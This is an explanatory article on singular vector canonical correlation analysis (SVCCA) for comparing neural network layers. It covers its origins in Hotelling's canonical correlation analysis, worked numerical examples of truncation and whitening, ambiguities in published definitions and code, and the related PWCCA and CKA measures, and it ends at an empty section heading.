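# Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and the comparison of neural network representations

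## What is compared when two networks are compared

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how similar two neural network layers are in their internal activity. The layers can belong to the same network or to different ones. SVCCA takes the activations of both layers on the same inputs, without needing labels, and returns a single score for how well they match, allowing any linear recombination of the neurons within each layer. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the method in *SVCCA* (2017) and tested it mostly on image classifiers. Other researchers later applied it to language models to study how those models handle grammar and meaning.

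One can also compare networks by their outputs alone. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call this functional similarity and distinguish it from representational similarity, which concerns the activity between input and output. SVCCA measures representational similarity. Networks can be functionally similar without being representationally similar, since they may produce nearly the same outputs through quite different intermediate steps.

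### A layer as a matrix and as a subspace

A network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes one number per input, its activation. The activations of a layer with p neurons on n inputs form a matrix with n rows and p columns. Each row contains the layer's activations for one input, and each column contains one neuron's activations for all n inputs. The layer's representation is this matrix with the mean subtracted from every column.

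Raghu and colleagues work with the columns rather than the more intuitive rows, which represent each input as a point in p-dimensional space. Each neuron is then a vector of n numbers, and the layer is the subspace its neurons span, which is the set of all weighted sums of these vectors. The next layer starts by forming such sums, so the subspace describes what the next layer can use. The subspace also depends on the inputs. The same neuron gives one vector on street photographs and another on X-rays, so a similarity score is always specific to a particular set of inputs.

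### Why neurons do not pair off

Two layers can't always be compared by matching each neuron in one with a counterpart in the other. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 7 in one layer need not resemble neuron 7 in the other. Reordering would solve this if both layers contained the same neurons, but they may not.

The variance of a centred column is the average of its squared entries. The correlation of two centred columns is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of the columns' lengths as vectors. It equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on their scale.

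Now take a layer with two neurons, x and y, and a second layer with neurons u and v, which is the first one rotated by 45 degrees: u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (y − x)/√2. On four inputs they might give:

| Input | x | y | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 | −1.41 | −1.41 |

No neuron on the right matches one on the left. Any neuron from one layer has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with any neuron from the other, the cosine of 45 or 135 degrees, so it accounts for only half of that neuron's variance. The rotation loses no information, because x = (u − v)/√2 and y = (u + v)/√2. If a neuron in the next layer computes 3x + y, a neuron with weight 2.83 on u and −1.41 on v computes the same number for every input. The two layers span the same subspace, so a score that rates them as different is measuring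 the choice of axes.

Raghu and colleagues wanted a score that stays the same when a representation undergoes an invertible linear transformation. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, the argument is that a following linear layer could undo any such transformation. Critics reply that these transformations do affect training, so perhaps they should affect the score too.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in their seed, the random starting point of training, and their accuracies ended up within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For each neuron in the first copy, they looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of the second. In the first convolutional layer, 17% of neurons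 had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers and fell to 75% in the fifth. Correlation only measures linear dependence, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

Some of this mismatch may arise because the networks use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. If one network uses six neurons for faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one matching leaves the sixth without a partner. Li and colleagues therefore let several neurons of one network jointly predict a neuron of the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. These predictions used an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, and were only modestly less accurate than predictions that used all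 of them. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the individual neurons that span them.

That conclusion is based on the two lowest layers. In the upper three, predictions were poor even with every neuron available, and Li and colleagues did not know why. The layers may really have differed, or the fitting may have failed.

Raghu and colleagues give a cleaner example from a toy task, in which two small networks with different seeds learned to compute four simple functions of a single number. The most active neurons of the two networks look unrelated when plotted over the inputs, but the best-aligned weighted sums of neurons look almost identical, apart from an occasional flipped sign. The one-dimensional input makes this a very easy case, but it shows how comparing networks neuron by neuron can miss real agreement.

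### Principal directions and the singular value decomposition

The responses of neurons within one layer also overlap, and a comparison has to account for this. Suppose neuron a responds to four inputs with 2.1, 0.8, −0.8 and −2.1, and neuron b responds with 1.9, 1.2, −1.2 and −1.9. The neurons are nearly copies, so their two columns of activations contain little more information than one.

We can make "hardly two" exact by using weighted sums of the neurons in which the squared weights add up to 1. Each choice of weights is a direction in the layer. The first principal direction is the one along which the inputs vary most, the second is the one with the most variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. For a and b, the first is (a + b)/√2, which holds 99% of the layer's total variance, and the second is (a − b)/√2, which holds the remaining 1%.

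The singular value decomposition finds all these directions at once. It factors the representation X into three matrices, X = U S Vᵀ. Each column of V holds the weights of one principal direction. S is zero except on its diagonal, which contains the singular values in decreasing order. The square of each singular value, divided by n, is the variance along the corresponding direction. The columns of U hold the inputs' positions along the directions, rescaled so that each column has length 1. In the example, the singular values are 4.47 and 0.45, and their squares are 20 and 0.2.

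SVCCA begins with truncation, which drops the small singular values to give a thinner matrix. It usually keeps enough directions to retain 99% of the variance. From the two columns a and b, truncation would keep only one direction.

### Four kinds of comparison

The two matrices can come from any source and have different numbers of columns, as long as their rows correspond. Researchers have used this freedom in four ways.

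Comparing the layers of one network shows how much the representation changes from input to output. Comparing a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, with the final network shows when each layer's representation settles. Raghu and colleagues did this for all layers at all the recorded steps, which was practical because no comparison required training anything new. Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) describes the same comparison for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time.

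Li and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Google Research used this kind of comparison to test whether networks trained on correct labels end up more alike than networks trained on random labels, which networks can only memorise. Comparing seeds also gives a baseline for other comparisons. If two seeds of one model have a similarity score of 0.6, a score of 0.55 between two different models is not evidence of a deep difference.

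The remaining comparisons are between different models. Raghu and colleagues compared a plain convolutional network with a residual network, whose extra connections let activity skip layers. Most of the linguistic work also compares different models. Such comparisons are the hardest to interpret, because differences in architecture, training data and training objective can all lower the score at once unless the experimenter holds some of them fixed.

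### What counts as a row

For an image classifier, a row is usually an image, but it can also be a single position in an image. The first layer in Li and colleagues' networks has 96 channels, each of which applies one filter at 55 × 55 positions. When Raghu and colleagues compare the same layer in two networks, they treat every position as a separate row, which here would give 96 columns and 3,025 rows per image. Positions in different layers do not correspond, so to compare different layers they keep one row per image and count every position in every channel as a separate neuron. This would give the first layer 290,400 columns.

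In a language model, each row usually represents a token, which is a word or part of a word, so a sentence of twelve tokens adds twelve rows to each layer's matrix. Researchers can also use one row per sentence, for instance by averaging its token vectors. Token rows are suited to studying properties of words, such as part of speech, which averaging would obscure. Sentence rows are useful when words do not correspond one to one, as between a text and its translation.

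Both networks must receive the same rows in the same order, because a correlation multiplies each entry of one column by the entry in the same position of the other. If we swap rows 2 and 3 of u in the table above and leave x and y unchanged, the correlation of u with each of them falls from 0.71 to 0. The neuron is as informative as before, but the comparison is now meaningless. When two language models split text into different tokens, the researcher must first bring both to a common unit, such as the whole word.

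This problem is harder in neuroscience because two animals never experience the same trial. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023) pairs trials in which different animals had the same target. To get a lower reference value, it shuffles the targets across recording sessions and uses activity from randomly chosen moments.

### Scores and probes

Researchers usually study what a language model's layer contains by training a probe, a classifier that learns from labeled examples to predict a property from a representation. To test for part of speech, they run the model on sentences in which annotators have marked every word as a noun, verb and so on. They keep the model fixed and train the probe, often just a weighted sum of neurons for each label, on the representations of some of the words. Its accuracy on the other words measures how well part of speech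 can be predicted from that layer.

A probe thus needs one representation and a set of labels, whereas a similarity score needs two representations and no labels. The methods also differ in computation: Raghu and colleagues count the linear probes that Alain and Bengio proposed in 2016 among the methods that train an additional network for each comparison. The larger difference is that probe accuracy concerns a specific property, though high accuracy may be partly due to the classifier, while a similarity score doesn't identify what the two layers share. A score of 0.7 could reflect shared information about grammar, word frequency, position in the sentence or some mixture of these.

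Like SVCCA, a linear probe treats the layer as a subspace and gives single neurons no special status, because a probe with freely chosen weights can compute the same functions from u and v as from x and y.

### Before 2017

The core of SVCCA is canonical correlation analysis, which Hotelling introduced in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936), eighty years before its use on deep networks. He wanted to know what two sets of measurements on the same individuals have in common, and considered only relations that "remain invariant under internal linear transformations of each set". For example, recording shoulder height and full stature should give the same result as recording shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown. He looked for the weighted sum of the first set and the weighted sum of the second that correlate most highly with each other, then for the next such pair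 uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations within these pairs are called the canonical correlations.

One of Hotelling's examples used the scores of 140 schoolchildren on two reading tests and two arithmetic tests. No reading test correlated with an arithmetic test at more than 0.24. The best pair of weighted sums, one of reading scores and one of arithmetic scores, correlated at 0.39. The second pair correlated at only 0.07, below its standard error of 0.08. Hotelling concluded that the data gave evidence of only one common factor. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hotelling, Harold* also credits him with principal component analysis, so both halves of SVCCA go back to his work of the 1930s.

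In *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications*, Zhuang, Yang and Cordes (2020) found that a growing number of neuroscience studies had used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) over the previous decade, most of them in its plain form. *Transient feedforward communication between somatosensory and premotor cortex supports goal-directed behavior* arranges recordings from two brain areas as two matrices, with samples as rows and neurons as columns. In 2015, Sussillo and colleagues used CCA to compare the activity of a model network with measured brain activity, a precedent that Raghu and colleagues cite.

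They also cite *Improving Vector Space Word Representations Using Multilingual Correlation* (Faruqui and Dyer, 2014), which aligned English word vectors with German, French or Spanish ones. Word vectors are lists of numbers computed from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text. The paper paired each English word with the foreign word that most often translated it, so that the rows corresponded, and kept the best-correlated directions as improved English vectors. On a standard test, the vectors' rank correlation with human ratings of 353 word pairs rose from 0.47 to between 0.67 and 0.68. For vectors from skip-gram, a newer neural method, most of the changes were too small to be significant. The paper used the correlations as a means of building better vectors.

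According to Raghu and colleagues, nobody had used CCA to compare the representations of deep networks with each other before they did. They applied the truncation step before CCA.

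## How SVCCA computes its score

Raghu and colleagues describe SVCCA as two steps, truncation and then CCA. In practice, a program that compares two activation matrices, X and Y, goes through six operations:

1. Centre: subtract from every column its mean.
2. Decompose: factor each matrix by singular value decomposition, X = U S Vᵀ, and Y in the same way.
3. Truncate: keep the smallest number of principal directions that together hold 99% of the variance.
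4. Whiten: rescale the remaining directions so that they all have the same variance.
5. Correlate: multiply the two whitened matrices and take the singular values of the product, which are the canonical correlations.
6. Average the canonical correlations.

SVCCA processes each layer separately up to and including whitening. Truncation therefore drops a direction that varies too little, even if both layers contain it. The two layers may also keep different numbers of directions, in which case CCA returns as many correlations as the smaller number.

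### Whitening and the canonical correlations

Suppose truncation is done, and let X and Y stand for the truncated matrices. CCA looks for weights a and b that make the weighted sums Xa and Yb correlate as highly as possible. Since the columns are centred, the correlation is

corr(Xa, Yb) = aᵀXᵀYb / ( √(aᵀXᵀXa) · √(bᵀYᵀYb) )

The two square roots are the lengths of Xa and Yb. XᵀX divided by n, the number of inputs, is the first layer's covariance matrix, which holds the average product of every pair of columns in X. XᵀY divided by n is the cross-covariance matrix, which holds the average product of each column of X with each column of Y. The n's cancel in the fraction.

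The denominator makes this hard to maximise, because a change in a alters the numerator and the length of Xa together. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give a short derivation that gets rid of it. They substitute

a = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) u and b = (YᵀY)^(−1/2) v

where (XᵀX)^(−1/2) is the inverse square root of XᵀX: multiplying XᵀX by it on both sides gives the identity matrix. So aᵀXᵀXa becomes uᵀu, the squared length of u, and the correlation becomes

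corr(Xa, Yb) = uᵀMv / ( ‖u‖ · ‖v‖ ), with M = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2)

M is the whitened cross-covariance matrix. The lengths of u and v no longer matter, so we can set both to 1 and ask which unit vectors make uᵀMv largest. Let M have singular values λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, with left singular vectors p₁, p₂, … and right singular vectors q₁, q₂, …. Then

uᵀMv = λ₁(p₁·u)(q₁·v) + λ₂(p₂·u)(q₂·v) + …

The squares of the pᵢ·u add up to at most 1, and so do the squares of the qᵢ·v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the whole sum can't exceed λ₁, and it reaches λ₁ when u = p₁ and v = q₁. The highest possible correlation is therefore λ₁, the largest singular value of M.

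For the next pair, CCA requires weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The dot product of Xa₁ and Xa₂ equals u₁·u₂, so u₂ must be at right angles to u₁, and likewise v₂ to v₁. The best remaining pair is then p₂ and q₂, with correlation λ₂, and later pairs follow in the same way. In their appendix, Raghu and colleagues use the matrix MMᵀ instead. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the canonical correlations, so the last step is to take square roots.

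The singular value decomposition already makes the principal directions of a layer uncorrelated, so whitening only requires dividing each one by its singular value. This leaves U_X, the columns that truncation kept from the U of X, and U_Y, the columns kept from the U of Y. M is then the product U_XᵀU_Y, whose entries are the correlations between each kept direction of one layer and each kept direction of the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) write SVCCA in this form in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

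The variance along a direction therefore affects the score only by determining whether truncation removes it. Among the remaining directions, one that accounts for half of the layer's variance has the same weight as one that accounts for a thousandth of it.

Whitening also requires some cleanup first. A neuron that gives the same output for every input becomes a column of zeros after centring, and no rescaling can give it the same variance as the others. Truncation removes such columns, along with those that vary very little.

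### A worked example

Let f1 to f5 be five columns of numbers, each with mean zero and length 1, and each uncorrelated with the rest. (Six inputs are enough for five such columns to exist.) We can think of them as five features of the inputs, which a layer may or may not respond to. Two layers have three neurons each:

| Layer | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10f1 | 10f2 | 0.1f3 |
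| Y | 10f1 | 5(0.6f2 + 0.8f4) | 0.1f5 |

Both layers respond to f1 in the same way. Y's second neuron mixes f2 with f4, a feature absent from X. The third neurons are very weak and unrelated to each other.

The neurons within each layer are uncorrelated, so they are already the principal directions. Their lengths are the singular values, which are 10, 10 and 0.1 for X and 10, 5 and 0.1 for Y. Plain CCA skips truncation. Whitening divides each column by its length, which gives f1, f2 and f3 for X and f1, 0.6f2 + 0.8f4 and f5 for Y. The matrix M has 1, 0.6 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The diagonal entries are the canonical correlations, and their average is 0.53.

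SVCCA first computes how much of each layer's variance lies along each singular direction. In X the squared singular values are 100, 100 and 0.01, so the first direction accounts for half the variance and the first two for 99.995%. In Y they are 100, 25 and 0.01, so the first direction accounts for 80% and the first two for 99.99%. Truncation keeps two directions in each layer. The remaining correlations are 1 and 0.6, and the score is their mean, 0.80.

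Plain CCA gives a third of the weight to two neurons that together barely respond to anything, and these two neurons account for the whole difference between 0.53 and 0.80.

### Why the method needs both steps

CCA without truncation is also unstable. Kornblith and colleagues point out that small disturbances can change its result a great deal when a matrix has a large condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. For X this ratio is 100. Suppose a small amount of f5 is added to X's third neuron, making it 0.1(f3 + f5). The change is a hundredth of the size of the other two neurons, but whitening rescales the third neuron to the same size as the others, and its correlation with Y's third neuron rises from 0 to 0.71. The plain CCA score rises from 0.53 to 0.77. The SVCCA score stays at 0.80 because truncation removes the third neuron in both cases.

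Raghu and colleagues argue for truncation with a different example. Subspace A has 50 dimensions. Subspaces B and C each have 200, of which 50 coincide with A. The other 150 are noise in B, but in C they are useful and different from anything in A. CCA finds the same perfect correlations between A and B as between A and C, even though A captures everything that matters in B and only part of what matters in C.

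Truncation can distinguish the two situations, but only by the number of directions it keeps. If B's noise is faint enough, truncation reduces B to 50 directions while C keeps about 200. The average score is 1 for both pairs with or without truncation, because A has only 50 dimensions and CCA returns 50 correlations, all equal to 1. Reporting only the score omits the distinction that the example was meant to show.

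Unshared directions can lower the score when both layers have them. For example, two layers of 200 dimensions might have 50 in common, while the other 150 in each are unrelated to anything in the other layer. Plain CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 and 150 of 0, so the average is 0.25 however much variance the unshared directions hold. If they hold less than 1% of the variance in each layer, SVCCA drops them and gives a score of 1. If each has as much variance as a shared direction, SVCCA keeps nearly all of them and the score stays near 0.25.

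This separates noise from useful content only if the noise is weak and the useful content is strong. Raghu and colleagues claim that many low-variance directions in neural networks are mostly noise. But the tutorial released with their code (notebook.community's *Introduction* is a copy) calls SVCCA a heuristic and warns that the assumption may fail for some networks, such as those with saturating nonlinearities, where a neuron's output levels off at a maximum or minimum.

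CCA is also needed, because matching the principal directions of X and Y by rank, first with first and second with second, can understate the layers' similarity. In the worked example, f1 and f2 have exactly the same variance in X, so the choice of a first direction is arbitrary. A program could return (f1 + f2)/√2, which has a correlation of only 0.71 with Y's first direction, f1. CCA finds f1 in both layers regardless, because it searches all weighted sums of the directions that were kept. Real layers seldom have exact ties, but two networks can easily represent the same features with different strengths, and then their principal directions come in a different order or mix the features differently.

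### The cliff at 99%

Truncation keeps or drops a direction entirely, so a small change in variance can cause a large change in the score. Changing both 0.1s in the example to 2 leaves the first two directions with 98.0% of the variance in X and 96.9% in Y. Both are below 99%, so truncation keeps all three directions in each layer. The correlations are again 1, 0.6 and 0, and SVCCA falls from 0.80 to 0.53.

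The layers share exactly what they shared before: f1 completely, f2 in part, and nothing else. Nor does the score slide down gradually as the third neurons grow. It stays at 0.80 until their length reaches about 1.42, where X's third direction passes 1% of the variance, and then drops to 0.53 at once. (Y's third direction passes 1% earlier, at a length of 1.12. That changes nothing yet, because the number of correlations depends on the narrower matrix.)

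Multiplying one neuron by 20 leaves the plain CCA score at 0.53, because CCA is invariant to invertible linear transformations. Kornblith and colleagues note that SVCCA's score is guaranteed to stay the same under such a transformation only if truncation keeps the same subspace.

Raghu and colleagues saw a mild form of the effect in their own networks, some of which contain batch normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales each neuron or channel of the previous layer, so the two layers differ only by a linear transformation. Their similarity was almost perfect. Raghu and colleagues attributed the small shortfall to the rescaling, because it changes which directions account for 99% of the variance.

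With hundreds of directions, adding or removing one changes the average much less than it does here. The score is more sensitive to the threshold when many directions lie close to it, or when one layer has a few dominant directions and a long tail of weak ones. Methods that weight directions instead of cutting them off, such as projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), do not have this sudden change in score at a threshold.

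### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

The 2017 paper gives two different truncation rules. In the main text, Raghu and colleagues keep enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, but in the appendix they keep the smallest number of directions whose singular values add up to 99% of the sum of all singular values. The rules differ because variance is proportional to the squares of the singular values.

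The unsquared rule keeps at least as many directions as the squared one, and often more, because squaring raises the share of the largest values. With 0.3 in place of 0.1 in the example, the first two directions of X hold 99.96% of the variance but only 98.5% of the sum of the singular values (20 out of 20.3). For Y the shares are 99.93% and 98.0%. Only the unsquared rule therefore keeps the third direction of each layer.

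| Length of the third neurons | Plain CCA | SVCCA, squared rule | SVCCA, unsquared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Under the unsquared rule, the drop occurs at a length of about 0.2, when the third direction holds only 0.02% of X's variance. A layer with many weak directions keeps far more of them under this rule, so its score is closer to plain CCA's.

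### Which average?

The last operation is similarly ambiguous. Raghu and colleagues define the score as the sum of the canonical correlations divided by min(m₁, m₂), which they call the size of the smaller layer. Taken literally, this means the number of neurons before truncation. The example would then score 1.6/3 = 0.53 even after truncation has removed the third directions, so removing them would have served no purpose.

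The formula is probably not meant literally. The same passage describes the score as the average correlation across aligned directions, and only two of those remain after truncation. The description of the algorithm marks the sizes after truncation with a prime, but the summary in the appendix omits the primes where they clearly belong, so the formula may be missing them too. Taken literally, the formula would also give layer X a score of only 2/3 when compared with itself. That is hard to reconcile with the almost perfect similarity of the batch normalisation layers, unless truncation removed almost nothing from them.

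Later authors divide by the number of directions kept after the singular value decomposition. Kornblith and colleagues do this in their formula, and *Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does the same in its definition of SVCCA, before applying a variant to language models.

### What the released code does

The code that accompanies the papers does not fully settle either question. In Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the main script computes CCA, and SVCCA appears only as an example in the tutorials. The introductory tutorial plots the singular values of one layer, chooses 20 directions without applying a 99% rule, and averages the 20 resulting correlations, which agrees with the later authors on the divisor. It also divides the sum of the 20 largest singular values by the sum of all of them, without squaring, and prints the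 result as "Fraction of variance explained". This is the quantity in the paper's appendix.

The layers in this tutorial come from two training runs of a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each layer has 500 neurons, and there are 10,000 images. Plain CCA gives an average correlation of 0.41, and SVCCA with 20 directions gives 0.73. The 20 directions account for only 51% of the sum of the unsquared singular values. A rule that kept 99% of that sum would keep many more directions and would not necessarily give the same score.

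The tutorial also tests a simpler method, which runs plain CCA on all 500 neurons and averages only the 20 highest correlations. This gives 0.96, compared with 0.73 for SVCCA. The scores differ because SVCCA selects 20 directions by their variance within each layer and averages all the resulting correlations, while the simpler method selects the 20 highest correlations across all 500 dimensions. With so many dimensions, CCA can produce substantial correlations even between unrelated data. On matrices of random noise of the same size, the simpler method gives 0.41 and SVCCA gives 0.04.

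Users may not notice that the mean in the script's own output is a third kind of average. By default, it covers only the highest correlations that together make up 98% of the sum of all the correlations. In the worked example, 1 and 0.6 make up the entire sum, so this mean would be 0.80 for plain CCA, which doesn't truncate by variance.

These defaults have spread to other software, including Ecco, a library for analysing language models. Its documentation page, Ecco's *Analysis*, includes the source code. Ecco's SVCCA function keeps 20 directions unless the user sets another number, regardless of how much variance they explain, and averages over those 20. Its plain CCA function returns the script's default mean, although it is described as returning an average of all the correlations. Two papers that both report "SVCCA" may therefore have computed different things, and their scores are comparable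 only if both state the truncation rule and the divisor.

### What the average hides

The mean correlation is one of several possible scores. Kornblith and colleagues also consider the mean squared correlation. A squared correlation is the share of variance in one weighted sum that the other accounts for, and partial matches score lower on this measure. The truncated example scores 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary mean.

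Huang and colleagues instead give more weight to the strongest matches. They compare attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens, using a matrix for each head with one row per question and one column per dimension of the head. Before adding up the canonical correlations, they apply the Fisher z-transform, which turns 0.6 into 0.69 but 0.99 into 2.65. The transform goes to infinity at 1, so they cap the correlations just below 1. They don't average the results, so a pair of heads can get a higher value just because more directions are kept.

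Any single number loses the pattern of the correlations. Two layers whose two directions correlate at 1.0 and 0.6 get the same SVCCA score as two layers whose directions both correlate at 0.8. SVCCA also returns the full list of correlations and the aligned pair of weighted sums behind each one. Plotting the list shows whether a middling score comes from a few strongly correlated directions with the rest unrelated, or from moderate correlation across all of them.

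### Convolutional layers

Convolutional layers can be very large. If every position in every channel is treated as a neuron, the first layer of AlexNet has 290,400 columns, and its covariance matrix has about 84 billion entries. Raghu and colleagues reduce the computation with the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel's map of activations as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The transform is a kind of rotation, so it leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. They prove that activations at different frequencies are uncorrelated if all earlier layers are convolution or pooling layers that wrap around at the image's edges, and if the data set contains every shifted copy of every image. The covariance matrix then splits into small blocks, one per frequency, each with only as many rows and columns as there are channels. They roughly estimate that this reduces the computation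 by a factor of about n³ for maps of n × n positions, or some 30,000 for a map of 32 × 32. Ordinary photographs don't satisfy the second assumption, but in a channel of a network trained on ImageNet, the covariances between frequencies were close to zero even without the shifted copies. Raghu and colleagues later found simpler methods, which they describe in another tutorial, copied on notebook.community as *CCA for Convolutional Layers*. If two layers have maps of the same size, one can treat positions as rows, as before. If the sizes differ, one can average each channel over all positions, or interpolate the smaller map to match the larger.

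## Projection weighting, kernel alignment and other measures

SVCCA either counts a direction in full or drops it. A year later, Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which keeps every direction and gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) omits the whitening step that both of these methods use.

### Projection weighting

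Morcos and colleagues objected to the plain average because it treats all canonical correlations as equally important to the layer. Networks seldom need the full dimensionality of a layer, so an average over all directions will usually understate how much two layers share. PWCCA replaces it with a weighted mean:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation, hᵢ is the matching weighted sum of X's neurons, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the column of X for neuron j. The weight αᵢ is large if many neurons in X respond strongly along hᵢ.

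In the worked example, X has the neurons 10f1, 10f2 and 0.1f3, and the canonical correlations with Y are 1, 0.6 and 0. The vectors hᵢ are f1, f2 and f3, so the weights are 10, 10 and 0.1, and PWCCA is (10 + 6 + 0)/20.1 = 0.80. Taking the weights from Y instead gives 10, 5 and 0.1, and the score rises to 13/15.1 = 0.86, because the partly correlated direction is weaker in Y. PWCCA is therefore asymmetric, and a paper that reports it should state which layer the weights came from. Kornblith and colleagues added the two values when they needed a symmetric score.

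If the third neurons have length L, PWCCA with weights from X is 16/(20 + L). It falls smoothly from 0.80 at L = 0.1 to 0.73 at L = 2, whereas SVCCA drops suddenly. The weighting also removes most of plain CCA's instability. When a little f5 is added to X's third neuron, PWCCA stays at 0.80 because the new correlation of 0.71 has a weight of only 0.14.

Morcos and colleagues supported the idea by comparing each layer at successive training checkpoints with the same layer at the end of training, in a convolutional network for images and in recurrent language models. Many canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They then compared an early checkpoint with one from halfway through training, and picked out the 100 directions that had changed least and the 100 that had changed most. At other checkpoints, the first group stayed stable and the second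 kept changing. They concluded that the stable directions carry the signal and that the others are probably noise.

The experiment is good evidence that a layer contains directions its performance does not depend on. It is weaker evidence for PWCCA's weights, because it sorted directions by stability, while PWCCA sorts them by how much of the layer's output they account for. The paper links the two through an explicit hypothesis that directions accounting for more of the output are likely to matter more.

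They also ran a synthetic test with a known answer. Each of two artificial layers had 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 of the neurons carried a signal that both layers shared up to a rotation, and the rest carried much weaker independent noise. As the number of signal neurons fell, the plain average increasingly underestimated the shared structure. SVCCA did better, and PWCCA was the most robust. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 (the paper writes only "0.1") against 1 for the signal, 180 noise neurons together hold about 8% of the variance. SVCCA then has difficulty because a 99% threshold has to keep most of the noise. The test made the noise weak by construction, so it shows how PWCCA behaves when the hypothesis is true but does not test the hypothesis.

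As an alternative, Morcos and colleagues considered averaging only the statistically significant canonical correlations, using Bartlett's test to estimate how many there are. They did not use this method because the test requires a computationally intensive iterative procedure.

PWCCA has a less obvious weakness, which comes from the absolute values in its weights. Rotating X's first and third neurons by 45 degrees replaces them with (10f1 + 0.1f3)/√2 and (10f1 − 0.1f3)/√2. The layer contains the same information as before, but f1 now appears in two neurons, so its weight rises from 10 to 14.1 and the score rises from 0.80 to 0.83. PWCCA therefore depends partly on the choice of axes, which CCA was supposed to make irrelevant.

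Squaring both the dot products in PWCCA's weights and the canonical correlations fixes this. Kornblith and colleagues prove that the result equals the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y's neurons explains. In the example, this share is 0.68, and it is 0.87 for the regression of Y on X. The asymmetry also makes more sense in this form, since one layer can predict a second better than the second predicts the first.

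Published definitions of the weights vary. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) defines each weight as the sum of the absolute values of the canonical direction over the inputs, without reference to the individual neurons. CCA scales all these directions to the same variance, so the formula, taken literally, would give nearly equal weights and a score close to plain CCA's.

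### Comparing inputs instead of neurons

CKA starts from the rows of the activation matrix X. The dot product of rows i and j is large when the layer responds strongly and similarly to inputs i and j. The matrix XXᵀ contains these dot products for all pairs of the n inputs, so it is n × n regardless of the number of neurons in the layer. CKA can therefore compare two layers by whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in both, without matching their neurons.

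The simplest way is to multiply corresponding entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and add up the products. Writing out the dot products and changing the order of summation gives

Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = Σₐᵦ (xₐ · yᵦ)² = ‖XᵀY‖²

where i and j run over inputs, a over X's neurons and b over Y's neurons, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The left side compares pairs of inputs. The right side adds up the squared dot products of every neuron in X with every neuron in Y. Comparing the similarities between inputs is therefore the same as comparing neurons across layers, provided that we compare all of them with all of them.

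Divided by (n − 1)², this sum is the linear case of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. HSIC grows when either layer's activations grow, so CKA divides by the values that each layer gets when compared with itself:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ when each is treated as a vector of n² numbers. It lies between 0 and 1.

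A kernel is a function that returns the similarity of two inputs, and different kernels give different versions of CKA. The linear kernel is the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues also tried the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, whose value decreases with the distance between two inputs. It can emphasise close neighbours, but in most of their experiments it gave similar results to the linear kernel. Since then, "CKA" has nearly always meant the linear version.

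With a linear kernel, centred kernel alignment equals the RV coefficient that Robert and Escoufier published in 1976, and Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951. The name comes from Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, who wanted to choose good kernels for a classifier. Their *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) added centring to an earlier measure and showed why it matters with a toy example. Every point sits at one of two places, each with its own label, so the kernel separates the labels perfectly. Without centring, the alignment between kernel and labels is √(α² + (1 − α)²), where α is the share of points at the first place. This is only 0.71 when the shares are equal. With centring, the alignment is 1 for any α.

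### CCA and CKA side by side

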